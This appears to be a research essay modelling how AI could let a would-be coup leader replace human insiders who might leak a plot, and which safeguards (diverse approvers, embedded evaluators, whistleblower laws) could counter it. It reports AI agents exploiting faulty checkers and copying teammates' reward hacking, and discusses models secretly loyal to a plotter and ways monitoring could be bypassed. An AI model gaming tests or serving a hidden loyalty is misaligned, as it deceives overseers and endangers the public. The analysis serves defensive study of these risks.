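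Google DeepMind had given up less human control. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI systems' help in improving their successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress, and that people would keep overseeing the process.

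The share of work that AI does is different from the share of human witnesses it replaces. Someone who supervises Claude on a task can still see what the task is for, so by this measure AI had not yet removed the last human observer from any of Anthropic's research. But one supervisor can oversee work that used to occupy several people, and may understand each part of it less well. The number of people who would notice a hidden project could therefore fall well before AI works without supervision.

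Armed forces have given AI a good deal of access, but this is different from replacing soldiers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military has put AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. Most of those users presumably still do their jobs and use AI as a tool.

### A loyal core and fifty outside recruits

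How much secrecy a plot gains from AI depends on whom the AI replaces. In a hypothetical example, a leader has a core of people loyal to him and to each other, and the core as a group has a 5% chance of exposing the plot in a year. He also needs 50 outside recruits who have necessary skills or positions but don't share those ties. Each recruit independently has a 2% chance of leaking in that year. The chance that everyone keeps quiet is 0.95 × 0.98^50, or about 35%, so the chance of exposure is about 65%.

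| Outside recruits still needed | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 65% |
| 40 | 58% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 0 | 5% |

If AI systems that never report anything replace 40 of the outside recruits, the chance of exposure falls to 22%. Replacing half of the core has almost no effect. Even if the whole core could not leak, the outside recruits alone would leave a 64% chance of exposure.

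Each insider adds most to the risk in a small plot, so replacing the last few recruits with AI helps the plotter most. Going from 50 outside recruits to 40 lowers the chance of exposure by 8 percentage points, while going from ten to none lowers it by 17. Automating a quarter of the work may therefore do little for a plotter. If it removed 13 of the 50 outside recruits, the chance of exposure would still be 55%. For the same reason, the last few people AI can't replace are unusually valuable to the public.

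The example assumes that the plotter never recruits the people AI replaces. Someone who learns the secret and then loses their job to AI is still an insider, and probably resentful. Replacing people can also attract attention. In Forethought's scenario, where a president fills the government with loyal AI systems, officials resign and there is an outcry in the media. But many organisations automate work for ordinary reasons, so mass replacement would be only weak evidence of a plot, as were the appointments that alarmed South Korea's opposition.

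### When the core is the weak point

Which people AI replaces may matter more than how many, but only if the core members are reliable, and close associates sometimes talk. Bolsonaro's aide gave evidence against him, and Buscetta, who testified against the Sicilian Mafia, was a member of it.

Suppose a leader needs only five outside recruits, each with a 2% chance of leaking, but the people closest to the leader have a combined 40% chance of exposing the plot. The total chance of exposure is 46%. Replacing all five recruits with AI lowers it only to 40%, because most of the risk comes from the people closest to the leader.

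Whether replacing part of the core would help depends on why it is unreliable. If each of its ten members has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance for the group is also about 40%, and replacing five of them lowers the total from 46% to 30%. If all ten would turn against the leader together, for instance because he had betrayed their cause, replacing five would leave the total at 46%, because the other five would still turn. He would have to replace all ten to lower it.

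Replacing someone therefore makes a plot safer to the extent that those who stay don't share that person's reasons for talking. Outside recruits with separate lives and loyalties are the least likely to share those reasons, so the original inference holds for a leader whose inner circle is loyal, but not for one whose associates have each begun to doubt him separately. A leader in the second position might well use AI to get rid of his allies first, and Forethought warns that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest supporters.

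### Less time in which to leak

AI could also shorten a plot. Forethought observes that building a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes many people a long time. AI from a single project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and automated factories could then build the weapons. A shorter plot gives each insider less time to talk. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the example gives these chances of exposure.

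| | Twelve months | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outside recruits | 65% | 23% |
| 10 outside recruits | 22% | 6% |

Finishing in three months with all 50 outside recruits is about as safe for the plotter as taking a year with ten.

The best measurements of acceleration concern AI research itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to internal data, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If a year-long plot with 50 outside recruits went 1.1 times as fast, its chance of exposure would fall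 only to 62%. At 2.9 times, it would fall to 31%. A plot might speed up much less than research, because it has steps that research doesn't, such as waiting for an election or a promotion.

Insiders also need time to work out what is going on, decide to speak, and find somebody who will listen. Suppose this takes two months, during which nobody leaks. The year-long plot then has a 59% chance of exposure and the three-month plot has 8%, so the delay helps the faster plot much more. If the authorities also need a month to respond, no leak from the three-month plot could arrive in time to stop it.

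Late exposure can still stop a conspiracy. South Korea's lawmakers learned of martial law only from the president's announcement, but they were able to end it, partly because the plan depended on soldiers and officials who had to choose how far to cooperate.

Those choices matter because, on Davidson's account, a minority can carry out a coup if the majority does nothing. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side, so the outcome depends on whom they expect to win. Davidson suggests that a plotter might need only 10% of a country's military AI systems to be loyal to him, provided that the other 90% stay inactive in a constitutional crisis. Exposing the plot in its final hours would achieve little if the systems able to resist it were designed to stay inactive.

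People have also reversed coups after they succeeded. Davidson says that in Ghana, discontent across society led military rulers to hand power back, because the country couldn't function without everyone else's cooperation. AI that could replace those people would weaken this protection as well. Warnings might then have to come before a seizure of power to be useful, whereas in the past they could still help afterward.

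### How alike the staff of an AI company are

The example treats outside recruits as independent of one another. Engineers at an AI company might not be independent, because they often share beliefs about the technology, own stock in the same firm and have friends among their colleagues.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had supported the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within a week.

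A 95% signing rate isn't enough to establish correlation, though it looks like a group acting together. If each employee had independently had a 95% chance of signing, about 730 would still have signed. As with plots, estimating ρ would take many such cases. The way the letter spread is better evidence of correlation. Employees could see the number of signatures growing, so their decisions were hardly independent.

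The letter has at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for a plot. Employees may have believed in Altman or thought that the board had acted badly. People who share such a belief, like those who share other creeds, would probably keep a leader's secrets only until he violated it. Money may also have mattered, because Altman's dismissal had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff who care mainly about their shares would have reason to stay quiet as long as silence protected the company's value. Some employees later described pressure from colleagues to sign. People who signed under pressure might still report wrongdoing if they could do so anonymously. The letter alone isn't enough to tell these motives apart, and many signatories may have had all of them.

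Supporting a chief executive in public is also very different from hiding a crime for him. The letter shows that staff can organise within a weekend against the people formally in charge, and they might use that ability against a leader who attempted a coup.

Some AI company employees have criticised their employers in public. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a right to warn about AI risks. The four current OpenAI employees among them all signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his equity. More recently, over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, which calls for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development (listed in 80,000 Hours'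 *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

These cases show that AI company staff don't all stay silent together. They are weaker evidence about leaks, since most of the signatories were stating an opinion rather than revealing a secret. Those who signed the large statement were also protected by their numbers, which a lone informant wouldn't be.

Correlation among staff would reduce what a plotter gains by replacing them with AI. If the 50 outside recruits in the example are engineers with the same 2% average but a ρ of 0.1, the chance of exposure starts at 33% instead of 65%. Replacing 40 of them lowers it to 17%, a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 43 if they were independent. The drop is smaller because employees who share views and incentives provide less protection in the first place.

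### AI systems as insiders

AI systems that replace people in a conspiracy may have enough information to expose it. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that governments should treat such systems as insiders. They note that models have covertly reported wrongdoing in tests, and that doing so with classified information in real use could count as a leak. They add that the tests were designed to provoke this behaviour, which may not carry over to ordinary use.

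Their main concern is that AI might harm national security, so they recommend monitoring models and blocking any unauthorised actions. The same controls could stop a model from warning somebody about a coup. A government that wants AI to keep legitimate secrets but report an illegal seizure of power would have to decide who may receive such a report.

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may well make the same choice. In the two-group example, suppose copies of one model replace the 40 outside recruits and either all report the plot or all stay silent. If they have a 2% chance of reporting, the total chance of exposure is 24%, barely above the 22% for systems that never report. The model would need about a 55% chance of reporting to protect the public as well as the 40 people did, whereas a 2% chance for each copy would be enough if the copies decided independently.

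One experiment suggests that copies don't always act alike. According to Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026), Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents that all used its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. They shared core instructions, including a rule against cheating, but each played a different scientist. After the group had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and the other 34 were "solved" in 27 minutes by exploiting that flaw.

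*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 14% of the agents cheated and a quarter blew the whistle. Some whistleblowers warned other agents, and some used a tool meant for bug reports to alert the human supervisors, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026). The agents' roles and places in the conversation seem to have been enough to make identical models behave differently. But this was a single group, so the result can't show how often a whole group of copies would stay silent.

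If copies of an AI model differed in whether they would report a plot, a large AI workforce would be dangerous to the plotter. With 1,000 copies, each having an independent one in 1,000 chance of reporting, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But if the model never reported, adding copies would not raise the chance of a report, just as adding members would not raise it in a human group where nobody would ever report.

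Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how far agents copy one another. The agents wrote programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code to pass it. In many experiments, agents could first look at a record of their teammates' work.

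When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents said nothing. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

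Differences between models were just as large. After one accepted cheat, 96% of agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 86% of those using gpt-4.1 and 58% of those using gpt-5.6-terra. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Someone who thought a team was equally likely to be using any of these four models would expect a 60% cheating rate and a correlation of about 0.58 between two copies, well above the 0.34 between partners in the dice game. The 0.58 estimate is very rough, because four models are a tiny sample and another set might differ much less.

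Vaid's experiments show that a model's behaviour when it works alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. Tests of whether a model reports wrongdoing may have the same weakness if the model is alone during the test. The experiments can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would keep quiet about a coup, because they concern cheating on programming tasks and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 also doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally the most resistant. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

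An AI willing to expose a plot still needs to tell someone outside it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. If the plotters were a company's leaders and controlled who read the transcripts sent for human review, an AI's report might never become a leak in the sense used here. Outsiders might also doubt a single model's account, and identical accusations from 40 copies of it would add little, because all 40 could be making the same mistake.

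### Hidden loyalties at different developers

AI systems from several developers may be more likely to expose a plot than copies of one model. A hidden loyalty to a particular person exists only if somebody put it there, and few people could do that at every leading company. If one developer's model secretly serves a plotter, other developers' models probably don't, and they might notice what it is doing. But if current training methods tend to produce models with harmful goals, several developers could have the same problem without anyone having planned it.

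Suppose three developers' models each have a 5% chance of secretly serving the same plotter. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that one actor, such as a government, has compromised all three companies, the overall chance rises to about one in 100, roughly 80 times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause.

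The argument also depends on developers being similarly capable. Forethought expects rising costs and faster progress to leave fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Models from companies far behind the leader might not understand what its systems were doing.

Models with separate loyalties can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked at different universities and still made the same errors on the hardest parts of the problem. AI developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods, so the models could all overlook the same warning signs even if none was loyal to the plotter. Vaid's results suggest that one model's misconduct might also spread to others if they read one another's work.

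## Safeguards that require people with different loyalties

Even if AI does most of the work that once required outside recruits, rules can still force a leader to involve people he wouldn't have chosen. A company might require several signatures before anyone changes whose instructions a model follows, and a legislature might require outside audits. These people provide less protection if they would all go along with the leader for the same reasons.

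If an illegitimate order needs the consent of every member of a panel, one objection blocks it, and the earlier leak formulas apply with objections in place of leaks. If the members decide independently, a large enough panel will almost certainly include an objector. Under the two-type model, however, adding members doesn't help if the whole panel is solid.

### Ten appointees or three outsiders

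Suppose a leader picks ten approvers and has an 80% chance of getting a panel on which nobody would object. Otherwise, each member has a 30% chance of objecting, so each member's overall chance of objecting is 6%. The table compares this panel with people who decide independently. All the values are illustrative.

| Panel | Average chance that a member objects | Chance that somebody objects |
|---|---|---|
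| Ten chosen by the leader | 6% | 19% |
| A hundred chosen by the leader | 6% | 20% |
| Ten independent people | 6% | 46% |
| Three from separate institutions | 6% | 17% |
| Three from separate institutions | 10% | 27% |
| Three from separate institutions | 30% | 66% |

The leader's ten people provide about as much protection as three and a half independent people with the same average chance of objecting. Three outsiders with that same chance would therefore provide slightly less protection than the ten. They would provide more if each had more than about a 7% chance of objecting, which is a low threshold for people whose careers don't depend on the leader.

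Separate institutions can still share a weakness. If there were a 50% chance that one party or one threat had silenced all three outsiders, their 66% would fall to 33%, still better than the leader's ten. The ten would do better if the chance of such a shared failure were above about 70%. They would also do slightly better if the leader judged loyalty poorly and had only a 30% chance of picking a solid panel.

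The calculations so far assume that one objection blocks the order. If a majority can approve it, the three outsiders, each with a 30% chance of objecting, block it only 22% of the time, and the leader's ten block it 3% of the time. A member who loses the vote could still warn somebody, but in the four plots compared earlier, nobody who refused is known to have done so in time. A rule could require every refusal to be reported automatically to a court or a legislative committee. Under such a rule, the Brazilian commanders' refusals would have alerted one of these bodies.

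### Who appoints approvers and who can dismiss them

A leader who can replace an approver gets more than one chance at approval. Suppose the approver has a 30% chance of objecting, which would block the order. If the leader can dismiss whoever objects and appoint a similar person, up to twice, the chance that the order is blocked falls to 2.7%, provided that the people he dismissed keep quiet.

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned rather than do so. His deputy also refused and left office, and Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. The departures were public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor and led the House of Representatives to begin considering impeachment.

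Approvers are more useful if different bodies appoint them, they serve fixed terms, and nobody can remove them without another body's consent, because these rules make them less dependent on one leader. The rules do not prevent approvers from sharing beliefs, which separate appointing bodies may favour without coordinating. Shared grievances can also make a two-person check fail even when the two have very different careers, as with the two guards who assassinated Indira Gandhi.

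Approval rules also need technical backing, because without it a chief executive could skip the panel. Forethought recommends information security strong enough to stop even senior executives from secretly changing a model's loyalties or using versions without safeguards.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators have traditionally tested AI models from outside the companies that develop them, but in autumn 2026 two companies gave some evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access.

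*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in more detail. Six METR employees can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, usually, the architecture of its models. It encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk.

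METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property, and Anthropic makes the final decision about what falls into those categories. METR can tell the public how much access it had.

Earlier terms were weaker. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. In METR's companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

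In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Under these agreements, whose details vary, the organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | What the company can withhold from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safeguards | Six people, with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk team | Information in agreed categories |
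| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and unconfirmed statements by employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
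| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own tools | Confidential information |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

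Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one audience besides the executives will see anything OpenAI redacts.

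The rules on talking to employees matter most for someone who wants to expose a plot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Still, an engineer who suspected the company's leaders would have little reason to approach an evaluator who had to tell the company first.

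### The ties that evaluators keep

Embedded evaluators don't have the same stake in a company's success as its employees. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. However, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, as 春夏冬 reports, because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet.

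Evaluators may still share much of the insiders' outlook. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The October terms partly answer this criticism, since Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. But the arrangement is voluntary, so METR's presence still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

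Using the same evaluator at several companies creates another common factor. Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a particular kind of hidden loyalty. If two companies used separate, independent evaluators, both evaluators would miss it 4% of the time. If one evaluator examined both companies with the same methods, it could miss the loyalty at both as much as 20% of the time. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although comparing the two might also help it notice things it would otherwise miss.

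Some evaluators could also miss a secretly loyal model because of what they test for. Apollo, for example, tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. If a chief executive had ordered his engineers to build a model that secretly obeyed him, the model might be doing exactly what its developer intended.

Apollo's dependence on OpenAI for access has already caused a dispute. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

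The public learned of the disagreement less than three weeks after the pilot began. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as essential. A company gains less from narrowing an assessment if it can't do so without the public knowing.

### Whistleblower protection and audits in three states

Evaluators are outsiders whom a company agrees to bring in. State laws can also make existing employees more willing to speak, or require audits whether or not the company wants them.

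| Law | In force | Main requirements for large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

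The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require such audits.

Whistleblower protection makes speaking safer for many insiders at once, as Italy's protection of mafia collaborators did. In the earlier example with R = 10, F = 10 and c = 4, an insider with immunity needed to think exposure was at least 70% likely before talking. If the law reduced c to 1, that threshold would fall to 55%. But the law protects insiders from their employer, not from prosecution, so it helps people who notice a plot more than those who have joined it.

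SB 53's own protections are also fairly narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other engineers, who may be the ones to notice something odd in a training run, would have to rely on more general laws.

Employees will judge the risk partly by what happens to their colleagues. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the alleged breach was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three deny mishandling sensitive information and say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Even if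 OpenAI is right, staff who believe the researchers may become more cautious at the same time.

Incident reports are less useful against a plot by a company's leaders, because the leaders would probably control what the company reported. An outside audit avoids this problem if the auditors can inspect the company themselves, but a yearly audit on a random date would have only a one-in-four chance of falling during a three-month plot. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

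### Oversight shared among institutions

Spreading oversight across institutions makes it harder for one person to appoint, pay or dismiss everyone involved. Forethought recommends that developers share their AI's capabilities with several independent stakeholders, and that both the executive and the legislature have the technical expertise to oversee frontier projects. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, whose models might check one another. Governments should also ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, according to Forethought. It advises against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

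South Korea's National Assembly illustrates how separate appointment can act as a safeguard. Voters had elected its members independently of President Yoon. On the night he declared martial law, the 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end it, including 18 from his own party. A committee of his own appointees might have decided differently.

Institutions that look separate can depend on the same thing. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a theoretical analysis of AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) count a method of restoring lawful control as independent only if those in control of the system can't alter, block, impersonate or revoke anything the method relies on, including staff and electricity. By this test, three agencies that must all use one company's login system have a single point of failure.

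Suppose each of the three agencies has an 80% chance of being able to stop a seizure of power. If they are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time. If the plotter also has a 5% chance of controlling the login system and being able to lock all of them out, all three fail 5.8% of the time, about seven times as often. Adding a fourth agency on the same system would barely help, because it couldn't reduce the 5%.

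Shared political loyalty is harder to prevent. The people who run a legislature, a regulator and an auditor can have separate budgets and computers but still owe their positions to one party. Longer, staggered terms make this less likely, though a party that wins several elections in a row could still fill every post.

### The costs of letting more people in

People who might expose a plot might also expose legitimate secrets, and including them gives spies more targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

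Evaluators can reduce the danger without giving up access. An earlier post by METR (2026) describes using animal codenames for unreleased models and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's output. Anthropic withholds most information about model architecture for a similar reason, since evaluators also work with its competitors. The evidence that would expose a plot often differs from what a competitor would want to steal. For example, an evaluator may need to know who ordered a change to a model's training, but not every detail of how the company trains it.

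Some risk will remain, and whether it is worth taking depends on the stakes. Suppose three outsiders add 3 percentage points a year to the chance of an ordinary leak. If the chance of a plot in any year is one in 1,000, and the outsiders raise the chance of stopping it by 50 percentage points, they prevent a seizure of power in one year out of 2,000. Letting them in is worthwhile if a seizure would do more than 60 times as much harm as the leak.

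Diverse approvers can also slow ordinary work. If each independently and mistakenly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, a panel of three blocks 14% of them and a panel of ten blocks 40%. This is a reason to use a few approvers with different loyalties rather than many, and to require their consent only for rare and dangerous actions, such as removing a model's safeguards or changing whom it obeys.

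Approval requirements are harder to design for emergencies. Under a rule that let a leader act first and seek approval within three days, South Korea's six-hour martial law would have ended before approval was due. It would be safer to let urgent actions go ahead but notify every approver immediately, so that they could object in time.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could abolish many of the safeguards before trying to seize power, but argues that no leader acting alone can remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. Other measures may survive if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. Some leaders might never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

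Abolishing a safeguard can itself be a warning of a plot, especially if the safeguard caused little inconvenience, because leaders who aren't plotting then have less reason to remove it. Suppose one leader in fifty is plotting and every plotter would abolish the safeguard. If only 5% of other leaders would do the same, its removal raises the chance of a plot from 2% to 29%. If the safeguard is so slow that half of them would abolish it, the chance rises only to 4%.

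Forethought also argues that even powerful people have good reason to support such protections now, because they can't be sure who would end up in control. This argument is likely to persuade rivals who fear one another, but it will be less persuasive to a leader who already expects to win. It would therefore be better to put the safeguards in place before anyone has that much of an advantage.
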